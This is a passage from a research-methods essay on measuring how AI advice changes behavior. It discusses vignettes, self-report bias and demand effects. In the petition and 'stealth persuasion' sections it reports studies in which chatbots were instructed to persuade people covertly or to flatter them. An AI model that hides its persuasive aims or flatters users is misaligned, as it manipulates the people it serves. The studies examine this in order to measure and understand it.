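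Describing a single applicant in a short paragraph was the format closest to the real leaflets, but it was the least accurate in the main sample and showed no reliable penalty for origin. Boredom is the likely reason, since 72 percent of participants in this format accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent in the side-by-side table. Students and staff at a Zurich university were far less accurate than the main sample, with errors of up to 28 points.

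Most vignette studies of AI advice use something like a single paragraph, with one dispute and one reply. Showing people an affirming and a critical reply side by side might keep them more alert, but it would also make the study's purpose obvious.

Even the best Swiss format got the overall level wrong, predicting that voters would reject about 21 percent of the real applicants when they had rejected 37 percent. Economists call a similar gap hypothetical bias, where people say they would pay more for something than they really pay. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of stated to real payment of 1.35 across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, though a few ratios were extremely high. The conventional estimate had been two or three. A larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, covers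 462 observations from 87 studies and finds that people overstate by a factor of two. It also examines remedies such as "cheap talk", a warning to participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay.

When people overstate what they would do, the estimate of a relative effect can still be correct. In the earlier example, 40 percent of relatives call within a week after affirmation, compared with 50 percent in the control group. If both groups overstate by a factor of 1.35, 54 and 67.5 percent will say they would call. The gap grows from 10 points to 13.5, but the reduction is still 20 percent. The relative effect is wrong only if affirmation changes how much people overstate. It might, since someone who has just heard that she was right has less reason to promise an apology she doesn't intend to make.

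Vignettes have done less well at predicting behavior in moral dilemmas. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told 192 students that five mice in a cage were about to get a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. Only 16 percent did not press the button, compared with 34 percent of 83 students who only imagined the choice. Answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas predicted the imagined choice but did not detectably predict the real one. However, only about 30 students facing the real choice declined to press the button, which leaves little data for finding a link. These students were also, on average, 55 percent sure that no shock would come, and none did, so even the "real" choice was partly hypothetical.

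A later experiment with 794 participants, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used real shocks to people. This time hypothetical answers did predict real choices "moderately", though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Real quarrels also have a history. Someone who apologized last time may feel that it is now her sister's turn, but short vignettes rarely include that history.

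The dilemma studies mainly asked whether a person's imagined choice predicts that same person's real one. For an experiment on AI advice, it matters more whether a difference between two groups carries over from imagined to real situations, and only the Swiss study tested anything similar. Its good result came from choices about strangers on paper, where even the real decision meant reading a description and ticking a box, which is very different from quarreling with a relative.

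### When a vignette is enough

A vignette is enough when the study is about how people read and judge, for example whether they notice that a reply is flattering them. It is also a sensible way to choose among many versions of a reply before running a longer trial, since the Swiss results suggest that a well-made survey can identify which features matter most. For some situations, such as a user describing plans to hurt someone, a vignette may be the only ethical option.

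Vignettes aren't enough for estimating how many people will apologize, or how long an effect lasts. Researchers who use them should include more than four disputes, since Cheng and colleagues found that ratings of rightness differed among the four they used, and should recruit people who might ask an AI about such disputes. A company with ten candidate versions of its chatbot could use vignettes to narrow them down to two, then test those two on people who are currently in a quarrel. It should also test one or two of the versions that did badly in the vignettes, because otherwise it won't learn whether the vignettes ranked the versions correctly.

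## Choosing the outcome: opinions, intentions, reported acts and observed acts

Researchers who recruit people in the middle of a quarrel and give half of them an affirming AI must also choose which outcome to measure. The table lists five options for the woman who has fallen out with her sister, starting with the one furthest from the behavior that matters.

| Outcome | Example | Cost | Typical failure |
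|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | She rates how right she was | A few seconds of survey time | Her opinion changes but her behavior doesn't, or the reverse |
| Intention | She says she will call within a month | A few seconds of survey time | She forgets, or it turns out to be harder than she expected |
| Act observed in the study | She writes and sends her sister a message during the session | Building and testing a way to do it | The act is small, and she might never have thought of it at home |
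| Reported act | A month later she says she called | A second survey | She misremembers, or gives the answer that makes her look good |
| Checked act | Her phone's call log shows the call | Permission, staff time and data protection | Some people refuse, and the log misses a visit |

At £12 an hour, a typical rate for online participants in Britain, a rating that takes 15 seconds costs 5 pence per person.

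The order in the table is only approximate. If someone signs a petition during a study, researchers know that she did, but it may not matter much to her. A reconciliation she reports a month later would matter a great deal, but researchers may not know whether it happened.

### Opinions and intentions

Opinions are the right outcome when the worry is about what people believe, such as whether a chatbot spreads a false rumor about vaccines. Even then, opinions measured right after a chat that people were paid to have can exaggerate AI's everyday influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one conversation with an AI that openly argued against people's views on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The study's main treatment, which covertly worked the same topic into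 people's chats for eight weeks, had about a tenth of that effect. Both effects are on opinions, and the effects on what people do could be smaller still.

Researchers can predict an act better by asking about the act itself. To predict whether someone will call their sister after a quarrel, for example, it is better to ask "How would you feel about calling your sister this month?" than "Were you right?" Conner and Norman report an average correlation of about 0.30, across 426 studies, between people's attitudes toward doing something and whether they later do it. Questions about whether the act would be pleasant predict behavior better (0.30) than questions about whether it would be useful or harmful (0.19).

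Intentions predict behavior somewhat better than attitudes do, with an average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies. For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies with 47,548 people. Intentions therefore account for about 17 percent (0.41 squared) of the variation in how much people exercise. Part of this correlation comes from people who already exercise and intend to continue. Conner and Norman report that after controlling for past behavior, the average correlation with behavior falls to 0.22 for intentions and 0.14 for attitudes.

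Experiments can show what happens when somebody changes a person's intentions, which these correlations can't. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* covers 47 such experiments. Conner and Norman describe a later review of 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, in which behavior again changed less than intentions (d = 0.41 against 0.64). They also report that experiments with larger effects on intentions tended to have larger effects on behavior, with a correlation of 0.57 across the 47 experiments and 0.50 across 11 on exercise. Intentions are therefore a rough but usable guide to which treatments will change behavior most.

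To affect behavior, an intention has to last until there is a chance to act on it. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated with behavior at 0.60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable, but at only 0.27 among those whose intentions had changed. A chat with an AI could easily produce an intention that fades by the next morning. Researchers who can't observe the act can at least ask participants again a week later whether they still intend to do it.

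Dablander and colleagues argued that studies of climate interventions must measure behavior to support meaningful conclusions. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) replied that changing behavior is a key goal but not the only valid one, and that they had openly stated that they measured only intentions. Their answer seems fair for a study that looks for promising messages, but researchers who claim that an AI changes what people do need to measure what people did.

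### Petitions, donations and clicks

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two preregistered experiments, they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The software assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the AI tried to get them to sign and was instructed not to reveal this aim. In the control group, it discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

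Afterwards, everyone could sign. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a first name, last name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organization, and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, so someone who said she wanted to sign and then closed the page did not count.

| Effect of the persuasive chat | Study 1 (8,000 responses) | Study 2 (9,950 responses) |
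|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's organization | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks in a tedious task | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The tedious task let people click up to 100 times, and each click raised 3 pence for the organization, so the 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7 pence. This effect also depended heavily on the child poverty petition and was no longer statistically significant without it. The outcomes are measured in different units, but the AI seems to have had the least success when people had to give up their own money or effort. Even these acts took little money or effort, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to something like getting vaccinated. They also note that participants were paid to sit through the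 chat, while a campaign can't count on people doing so.

The larger effect on petition signing in study 2 is hard to explain because the researchers had added prompts designed to get people to act, switched to newer models and replaced two of the petitions. The new prompts can't account for the whole increase, since a prompt used in both studies, which told the AI to give facts about the issue, raised signing by about 12 points in study 1 and 16 in study 2.

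People signed within minutes of the chat, so the experiments do not show whether the AI would have changed anything they did a month later. But even a brief influence can have lasting consequences if it leads to an act that is hard to undo. A signature can still stand after the signer has returned to their earlier opinion, and a resignation letter or a furious message to a sister may already have been read by the time the sender regrets it.

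### Whether opinions show which AI gets people to act

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the chats that changed opinions most got the most signatures. In study 1 they compared 15 versions of the chat, combining five models with three kinds of prompt. In study 2 they compared eight persuasion strategies, such as stirring up emotion or helping people plan when and how to act. The correlation between a chat's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 across the versions in study 1 and 0.18 across the strategies in study 2. They conclude that findings about attitudes may generalize poorly to behavior.

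Thousands of people took part, but each correlation rests on only 15 or 8 data points. A standard way to get an approximate 95 percent interval is to convert the correlation r to a new scale, on which the standard error depends only on the number of points n:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For study 2, z is 0.18 and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from −0.69 to 1.06, or from −0.60 to 0.79 when converted back to correlations. For study 1, the interval is −0.47 to 0.55. A true correlation of 0.5 is consistent with both studies, so opinions could be about as good a guide as intentions were in the older experiments.

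Random error in each data point also tends to pull a correlation toward zero. If the errors in the two outcomes are unrelated, then roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(A × S)

Here A is the share of the variance in the attitude effects that reflects real differences between versions, and S is the same share for signing. Each version in study 1 had about 430 participants, so chance alone could give its signing rate a standard deviation of up to 2.4 points. If the real effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, S would be 2² / (2² + 2.4²) = 0.41, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.38, even if the attitude effects contained no error.

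Error is less of a problem in Study 2, which had about 1,000 people per strategy. The researchers' test for differences in signing between strategies gave 22.4, whereas chance alone would give about 7. This suggests that about two-thirds of the variance between strategies was real, in which case a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.5. Error can also raise the correlation, because a strategy that happens to be tested on more easily swayed people will do well on both outcomes.

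Comparing particular prompts is more informative. In study 1, the prompt to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but signing rose by about the same amount with either (12 and 13 points). In study 2, the facts prompt was again among the best for changing attitudes but came last for signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points against about 20 for the other strategies (a rough interval for the gap is 1 to 7 points). The prompt that raised signing most, by 23.7 points, let the AI choose freely among all the strategies. This is decent evidence that giving many facts changes opinions more than it gets signatures, and the researchers had preregistered this analysis for study 2.

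The effects also appeared in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible because someone who already wants to protect trees has little room to become more supportive and may only need a push to sign. The researchers checked whether the rating scale's upper limit could explain the pattern and found that it could not. Similarly, in a quarrel, an affirming AI could hardly change the rating of a woman who is already certain that she is right, but still get her to send an angry message.

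Older research on persuasion suggests otherwise. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of the versions was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior, and intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. O'Keefe recommends measuring intentions when testing messages in advance.

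The two findings may be compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues correlated signatures with support for the petition, which is an attitude toward a cause. Someone can support protecting trees but not sign because they don't want emails from the Woodland Trust. The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to sign before sending them to the petition website. Comparing those answers with completed signatures across the versions would test O'Keefe's claim more directly.

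The effort an act takes probably matters too. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened beliefs the most (by 2.3 percent), writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most (by 2.6 percent), and stirring up negative emotions increased willingness to share information the most (by 12.1 percent). None of the eleven increased the work people put into a task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it.

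A company that wants to know which of two chatbots gets more people to act should therefore count acts. Opinions and acts may still be related, and a chatbot that changes opinions can also change behavior. In both petition studies, the AI increased both support and signatures on average.

### Advice that people say they followed

A study session usually ends before people can act on advice about their health, career or relationships, so Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked participants later what they had done. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the British population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight of the nine groups discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the AI was told to be especially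 careful, whether it was told to give concrete advice, and whether it was given the person's background and answers to earlier questions. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said that they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Nobody had told the control chatbot to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange.

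The 75.6 percent includes people who follow easy suggestions from anyone, would have done the same thing without advice, or tend to say yes in surveys. The control group contains such people too, so subtracting its figure removes much of their contribution. This leaves an effect of 16 percentage points, with an interval from 10 to 22.

Even the 16-point difference must be described carefully, because the two groups got different kinds of advice. One person may have been told to see a doctor, and another to try a new board game. The estimand is the effect of discussing a personal problem, instead of a hobby, on whether people say they followed the AI's advice. It is not the effect of AI on seeing a doctor, because nobody knows how many people would have gone anyway. Adding a control group without AI would not reveal that number if participants were asked only whether they followed advice,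 since the control group would have received none.

Researchers could have the AI write advice for every participant before random assignment, based on a description of the problem, and then show it to only half. Three weeks later, they would ask everyone about the specific acts in their own advice, such as "Have you seen a doctor about your back?" If 50 percent of those who saw the advice had gone, and 40 percent of those who hadn't, seeing the advice would have raised the share who went by 10 percentage points.

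Comparing the eight advice groups with one another avoids part of this difficulty, because all of them discussed the same kinds of problems. When the AI had personal information, 77.7 percent said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not, a difference of about 4 points (interval from just above 0 to 8). The AI gave no more advice in one case than in the other, so the amount of advice probably doesn't explain the difference.

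Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the chat, but there was no detectable difference at the follow-up. Those who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point more helpful on a five-point scale. But the same was true of hobby advice, and the researchers had not randomly chosen who would follow the advice. They point out that people who like to give the answer they think the researchers expect might report both following the advice and feeling better.

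The follow-up was fairly cheap. The researchers paid £18 an hour for it, so ten minutes would cost £3 per person, and about 95 percent of participants came back. Participants reported acts in ordinary life, weeks after the chat, which could not be observed in the petition studies. The researchers could not verify these reports, and they name faulty memory and the wish to look good as possible problems.

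### How wrong reports can be

Medical researchers have often compared what people report with what they did. In *Overreporting of adherence to hepatitis C direct-acting antiviral therapy*, patients who inject drugs reported taking 95.1 percent of their medicine on average, but objective measurements gave 76.0 percent. Self-reported AI use also often differs from the use recorded in logs.

Reporting errors can also grow during a study. *Effectiveness of NSW health get healthy telephone coaching in adults* found that people in an Australian coaching program reported losing 2.7 kg over a year, while measurements at their doctors' offices showed a loss of 0.8 kg. People reported weighing about 0.5 kg less than they did at the start, and 2.4 kg less at the end. Only 39 people still reported their weight by then, so the exact figures are uncertain. After a year of coaching, people may have felt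 more pressure to report a good result.

Random assignment doesn't prevent bias if a treatment changes how people report their behavior. In *Effectiveness of text messages for decreasing inactive behaviour*, a small trial with people who had knee arthritis, 12 of the 18 who got messages said they had become more active, compared with 4 of 19 in the control group. Their reports bore little relation to objective measurements of how much they moved.

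The 16-point difference in advice-following shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone who followed the advice says so, but some of those who ignored it claim to have followed it. Then:

share who say they followed = share who did + false claim rate × share who did not

The false claim rates below are invented, but each row produces the answers that Luettgau and colleagues received.

| False claim rate, personal advice | False claim rate, hobby advice | Really followed personal advice | Really followed hobby advice | Real difference |
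|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 76% | 60% | 16 points |
| 33% | 33% | 63% | 39% | 24 points |
| 60% | 33% | 39% | 39% | 0 points |

When both groups make false claims at the same rate, self-report makes the effect look smaller than it is. If people are more embarrassed to admit that they did nothing about their health than that they never tried a board game, self-report can show an effect where there is none. More participants wouldn't correct either error.

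### Checking what people did

Researchers can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the participant's memory or honesty, such as a clinic's records of appointments or an employer's records of resignations. These records usually exist already and cover a long period, but researchers need permission to use them, and they contain only what the institution collects. A participant who was advised to see a doctor and went to one at a different clinic will look as if she ignored the advice.

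For acts that leave no official record, participants can send a receipt, a booking confirmation or a screenshot of a call log. This costs little, but it is a nuisance, so people who did what they said may not bother. Sensors such as step counters and pill bottles that record each opening don't rely on anyone remembering. But they can mislead, since a person may leave the counter in a drawer or open the bottle without taking a pill. Wearing a counter may also make people walk more, so both groups have to wear one.

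The other person in a quarrel is often the best witness. If the woman says that she called to apologize, her sister can say whether she did and how it went. The sister doesn't know which AI the woman talked to, so she has no reason to favor either group, though she may have her own version of the quarrel. Researchers should ask participants for permission to contact the other person before assigning anyone to an AI. If they ask afterwards, people who have just heard that they were right might refuse more often, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Researchers should also wait to contact the sister until the period they are studying is over, because a message from them could prompt the sisters to talk.

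Researchers can check a random sample of reports instead of all of them. Suppose 75 percent of the treatment group and 60 percent of the control group say they called. Researchers randomly select 100 people from each group who said they called, and confirm 60 calls in the treatment group and 75 in the control group. If those who said they didn't call told the truth, the estimated rates are 75% × 0.60 = 45% and 60% × 0.75 = 45%, so the 15-point effect disappears. But with only 100 checks per group, the corrected difference is uncertain by about 9 points in either direction. Checking 400 per group would reduce this to about 4 or 5 points, not counting the uncertainty in the survey itself.

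Even an accurate record can leave out what matters about an act. A call log can show that the woman phoned her sister and talked for eleven minutes, but not whether they argued or made up. To find that out, researchers would still have to ask one of them, and preferably both.

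## Demand effects: when participants guess what is wanted

A demand effect is a change in what participants say or do caused by their guess at what the researchers want or expect. For example, a participant may phone her sister because she thinks the researchers hope she will. An accurate call log doesn't solve this problem, because it records that she made the call but not whether she would have made it outside the study.

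### From a cue to a changed answer

The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem in 1962. As Mummolo and Peterson (2018) explain in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, he worried that participants try to be "good subjects". They use the recruitment notice, the study materials and any contact with the researchers to work out what the researchers expect, and then behave accordingly.

Suppose an AI repeatedly tells the woman that she did nothing wrong, and a survey then asks how willing she is to apologize. The flattery followed by this question cues her to guess that the study is about whether flattery makes people stubborn. She wants the researchers to get their result, so she rates her willingness 3 instead of 4.

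Any of these steps can go differently. She may not be paying attention, or she may pick 5 because she guesses that the researchers want AI to bring families together. She may also guess correctly and pick 6 to spite them. Demand can therefore exaggerate an effect, hide it or reverse it.

According to de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, participants may go along with the researchers out of kindness, conformity, a misguided wish to help science, or hope of something in return. They also cite a 2010 review by the economist Daniel Zizzo, who points out that some participants take the design of the study as a hint about how to behave, without trying to please anyone.

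In an experiment with two groups, demand biases the estimated effect only if it differs between them:

measured effect = true effect + (demand in treatment group − demand in control group)

If every participant adds 0.3 points to seem kind, both groups' averages are too high, but the difference between them is correct. But if demand effects lower the flattered group's answers by 0.2 points and raise the control group's by 0.1, a true effect of −0.2 will look like −0.5.

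### Why studies of AI are exposed

In many AI studies, participants can guess the purpose from the treatment, because the chatbot plainly flatters people or argues for one side. Researchers often ask the same question before and after the chat, so participants can see what is supposed to change. Most participants also come from paid survey platforms. Mummolo and Peterson describe workers there as experienced and attentive to what researchers expect, since a rejected task costs them money and can bar them from later studies.

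*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2024 American presidential election, had all three features. The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans online, who rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI promoting one of the two, and rated their preference again. In the instructions, the researchers said the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and described the AI as neutral and non-judgmental. Nature Asia (2025) nevertheless reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Both accounts could be true, since participants could soon infer the AI's aim from its repeated praise of one candidate.

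Comparing the pro-Harris group with the pro-Trump group does not remove demand effects here. Participants who want to please the researchers would move toward Harris in one group and toward Trump in the other, so the difference between the groups would include both biases.

*Nature* published the referees' comments with the study. No referee mentioned demand effects by name, but one worried that people on a survey platform, who expect to complete a task, might be easier to persuade than voters in a real campaign. The researchers added a caveat that people who sign up for panels and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects. This caveat is about who takes part, which is a separate problem from participants wanting to please the researchers.

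Two further experiments by Lin and colleagues, on elections in Canada and Poland, give some indirect evidence about demand effects. When the researchers forbade the AI to use facts and evidence, it persuaded people significantly less, even though it still openly promoted the same candidate. If participants had only been giving the answers they thought were wanted, they could have moved just as far without the facts. But a vaguer argument may also be a weaker cue about what is wanted, so this doesn't rule out demand effects.

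Demand may also have played a part in the eight-week study of covert persuasion, where the covert treatment had far less effect than an AI that openly argued with people. Covert persuasion gives participants few clues about what the researchers want, so demand could explain part of the gap, but the open AI also spent a whole conversation on the topic.

### Expecting AI to help, and being watched

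A placebo effect comes from what participants expect a treatment to do for them, regardless of what they think the researchers want. Someone who believes an AI is helping her may sincerely feel helped, and would say so even in a private diary.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this with word puzzles and a fictitious AI. They told one third of 369 participants that an AI would read their faces through a webcam and adjust the difficulty, and another third that it would adjust to their mistakes. The rest expected no help. The descriptions raised people's expectations but did not significantly change their error rates. In a second experiment, 100 people did puzzles both with and without the webcam story. They rated their own performance higher when they believed the AI was helping, but made about as many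 errors either way.

Participants' ratings of how much an AI helped them are therefore weak evidence that it did. The standard remedy is to give the control group a sham version of the AI and describe it in the same way. Kosch and colleagues found 27 publications on computer interfaces that dealt with placebo effects, and only four used such a control. A sham chatbot is harder to build, because people quickly notice if it gives no real replies. Researchers can at least describe the treatment and control chatbots in the same words.

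Expectations may matter less for persuasion. A referee suggested to Lin and colleagues that people might trust an AI as more objective than a human. In response, they pointed to recent working papers that varied whether participants believed a message or partner was human or AI, and found no significant differences in how much their beliefs changed.

Whether to remove a placebo effect depends on what the study is meant to estimate. A company may want to include the effect if its customers will have the same expectations as the participants. It would not want to include demand effects, because its customers will not be trying to please a researcher.

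People may also change their behavior because they care how they look. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people sorted 50 blurred images into categories and could switch to an AI's answer each time. They could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy, and everyone joined a short video call at the end. Half knew that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had followed the AI. This group followed it 4.5 percentage points less often and was 2.7 points less accurate than the other half. The instructions did not suggest that using AI was good or bad, so the likely reason is embarrassment. Interviewing people about their chatbot use could change that use in the same way.

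### How large demand effects are

The usual test is to tell some participants the hypothesis and see whether their behavior changes. Mummolo and Peterson did this in five surveys with more than 12,000 people, repeating five well-known political science experiments. In one experiment, participants chose between news items from Fox News, MSNBC and USA Today. Some got no information about the study's purpose, some got a hint, and others read that the researchers were testing whether people prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In another version, the researchers told different groups to expect opposite results.

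For each experiment they compared two treatment effects:

change due to demand = effect among informed people − effect among uninformed people

On average, revealing the hypothesis made no detectable difference. The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answering in line with the hypothesis. The bonus changed the results in some of the experiments, but had no detectable effect when the researchers pooled them all.

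According to the World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects*, De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, mostly on Mechanical Turk. The eleven tasks included sharing money with a stranger, choosing between risks, and doing tedious work. A weak message told participants that the researchers expected people to do more, or less, than they normally would. A strong message said that participants would "do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than normal. The gap in behavior between people who got opposite messages averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak wording and 0.6 with the strong wording. Participants can therefore respond to researchers' wishes when these are plain enough.

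*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) tested 2,254 people with a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an attempt to change attitudes toward a group. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but not how they answered.

The average effect is larger across a wider range of studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found that stating a hypothesis moved answers toward it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effects varied so much that the prediction interval, where a new study's effect would probably fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. A researcher therefore can't correct for demand by subtracting 0.21 from every result.

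An effect of 0.21 is small, but so are many effects of AI. For example, the prompt that changed attitudes most in the first petition experiment had an effect of about the same size. Most studies don't tell participants the hypothesis, so demand effects in them are probably weaker than in these tests. But they could still account for a large part of an effect this small.

Demand is less likely to reverse a large effect. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tests whether a dishonest researcher could manipulate a result by pushing the two groups in opposite directions. In four classic comparisons, with participants in a laboratory and on two online platforms, strong messages never eliminated or reversed a real difference. But they produced some false positives in larger online samples where the true difference was about zero, which is a particular concern for studies testing whether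 a chatbot has no effect.

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. That seems right for the economics experiments they have in mind, where participants' choices usually affect their pay. It is less certain for ratings people give straight after an AI has praised them.

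### Why the reassurance may not carry over

Survey participants may show small demand effects because they aren't paying attention. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) suggests this explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's results, and their data partly support it. Without any information, 33 percent of people picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, compared with about 15 percent expected from random guessing. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share by only 14 to 19 percentage points.

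This makes demand effects hard to detect:

average change = share of people who newly learn the hypothesis × change among those people

Suppose the message informs 15 percent of participants, and each of them shifts by 0.3 standard deviations. The average change is then 0.045 standard deviations. With 2,000 people in four equal groups, the standard error of the difference between two treatment effects is 4/√2,000, or about 0.09 standard deviations, so the researchers would almost certainly miss a change this small. If an obviously flattering chatbot gave 80 percent of people the same idea, and each of them shifted by the same amount, the average change would be 0.24.

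Inattention can't be the whole explanation. Participants read carefully enough to respond to the treatments, since four of the five political experiments produced about the same treatment effects as the originals. But chatting takes more attention than reading a paragraph, because people have to type replies.

A chatbot that reacts to every message with praise or disagreement also gives participants cues that ordinary surveys lack. In laboratory experiments, demand effects came mainly from subtle signals during contact with the researchers. Mummolo and Peterson give the absence of such contact as one reason to expect weaker demand effects online, but a chatbot's reactions bring back some of those signals.

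There is also little evidence on whether asking a question twice distorts the results. In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended measuring the outcome before and after the treatment whenever possible, because this makes estimates more precise and did not seem to distort them. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* criticizes this conclusion for resting on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. Even so, by January 2025, 88 publications had cited the 2021 paper solely to justify such designs.

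The experiment with warning labels provides some evidence against demand effects, because the labels did not reduce the sycophantic chatbot's influence. If participants had been trying to give the researchers the answers they wanted, a warning about the harms of flattery should have made them resist it. But all the participants talked to a sycophantic AI, so the experiment did not test whether demand effects change the difference in influence between a sycophantic AI and a neutral one.

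### Putting bounds on the effect

De Quidt and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much demand could distort responses. Researchers push some participants' answers up and others' down, then use the two sets of results as limits on what people would have said without demand.

Suppose researchers compare a flattering AI with a neutral control AI. In each group they tell one third of participants that they expect people to be more willing to apologize than usual, tell another third that they expect less, and give the rest no message. These are invented average ratings of willingness to apologize, from 1 to 7:

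| | "We expect less" | No message | "We expect more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering AI | 4.1 | 4.25 | 4.4 |
| Control AI | 4.6 | 4.75 | 4.9 |

The plain estimate is 4.25 − 4.75 = −0.5. If demand had pushed the flattered group up and the control group down as far as the messages did, the true effect would be 4.1 − 4.9 = −0.8. If it had pushed each group the other way by the same amount, the true effect would be 4.4 − 4.6 = −0.2. The effect therefore lies between −0.8 and −0.2, so demand alone cannot explain why flattered people are less willing to apologize.

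These bounds don't yet account for sampling error. With 400 people in each of the six cells and a standard deviation of 1.2, adding the usual 95 percent margin widens the range to about −0.97 to −0.03. With 200 per cell, the range includes zero.

The method assumes that people on average go along with the messages instead of defying them. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by comparing the same people's choices with and without messages. Their *Online Appendix* reports that 180 of 266 people complied and 7 defied in a money-sharing game, and that 146 of 247 complied and 16 defied in a task about risk.

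The other assumption is that the messages influence answers at least as strongly as the study's own cues. De Quidt and colleagues think the weak wording is enough for typical experiments. But an AI that spends eight turns telling someone she owes nobody an apology might be a stronger cue than one sentence from a researcher. The strong wording would be safer, but if it moved answers by the average of 0.6 standard deviations, the bounds in this example would run from about −1.22 to +0.22, and the researchers could not tell whether flattery lowers willingness to apologize.

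A less cautious approach is to give both groups the same message, so that they have the same idea of what the researchers want. Here the effect is −0.5 whether both groups read "more" (4.4 − 4.9) or "less" (4.1 − 4.6). De Quidt and colleagues tried this in an experiment on whether pay makes people work harder, and every estimate was within 10 percent of the ordinary one. The approach requires further assumptions, chiefly that the message makes the two groups' guesses alike and that both groups respond to it equally.

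Bounding triples the number of groups. It also requires telling some participants that the researchers expect one result and others that they expect the opposite. At least one of these statements is false, so participants need an explanation afterwards.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest precaution is to tell participants little about the study's purpose. A consent form can truthfully describe "a study of how people talk with AI" without mentioning flattery or another group. This helps keep participants blind, meaning they don't know which condition they are in. In a double-blind study, the staff who deal with participants or score their answers don't know either. Blinding staff is easy, but it is hard to keep participants blind when the AI gushes over everything they write.

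A cover story goes further and gives participants a false or misleading purpose. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study of racial attitudes that claimed to be about "people and places in the news" and added unrelated questions. Researchers have to correct a false story afterwards, and people who discover a deception may trust the next study less. The story can also change the treatment. For example, an AI instructed to promote a candidate may well be more persuasive if researchers tell participants it is neutral.

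Researchers can measure the outcome days later, in a survey that appears unrelated. If the survey has a different name and places the question about apologizing among questions on other subjects, participants have little reason to connect it with the chatbot. But some won't take the second survey, and the researchers need permission to link the two sets of answers, which they must get without revealing the connection.

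Pleasing the researchers takes more effort if the study measures an action, such as signing a real petition, than if it measures a rating. But a little extra effort may not deter participants. In one task, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the researchers was worth as much to participants as a 20 percent increase in the payment for their effort.

Researchers should ask all participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, which takes a minute. An open question is better than a list of possible answers, which may suggest the hypothesis. Researchers should report the answers by group but keep participants who guessed correctly in the main analysis. In a study of AI flattery, for example, the flattery may make the purpose easier to guess, so removing those who guessed it would take different kinds of people out of each group and undo the random assignment.

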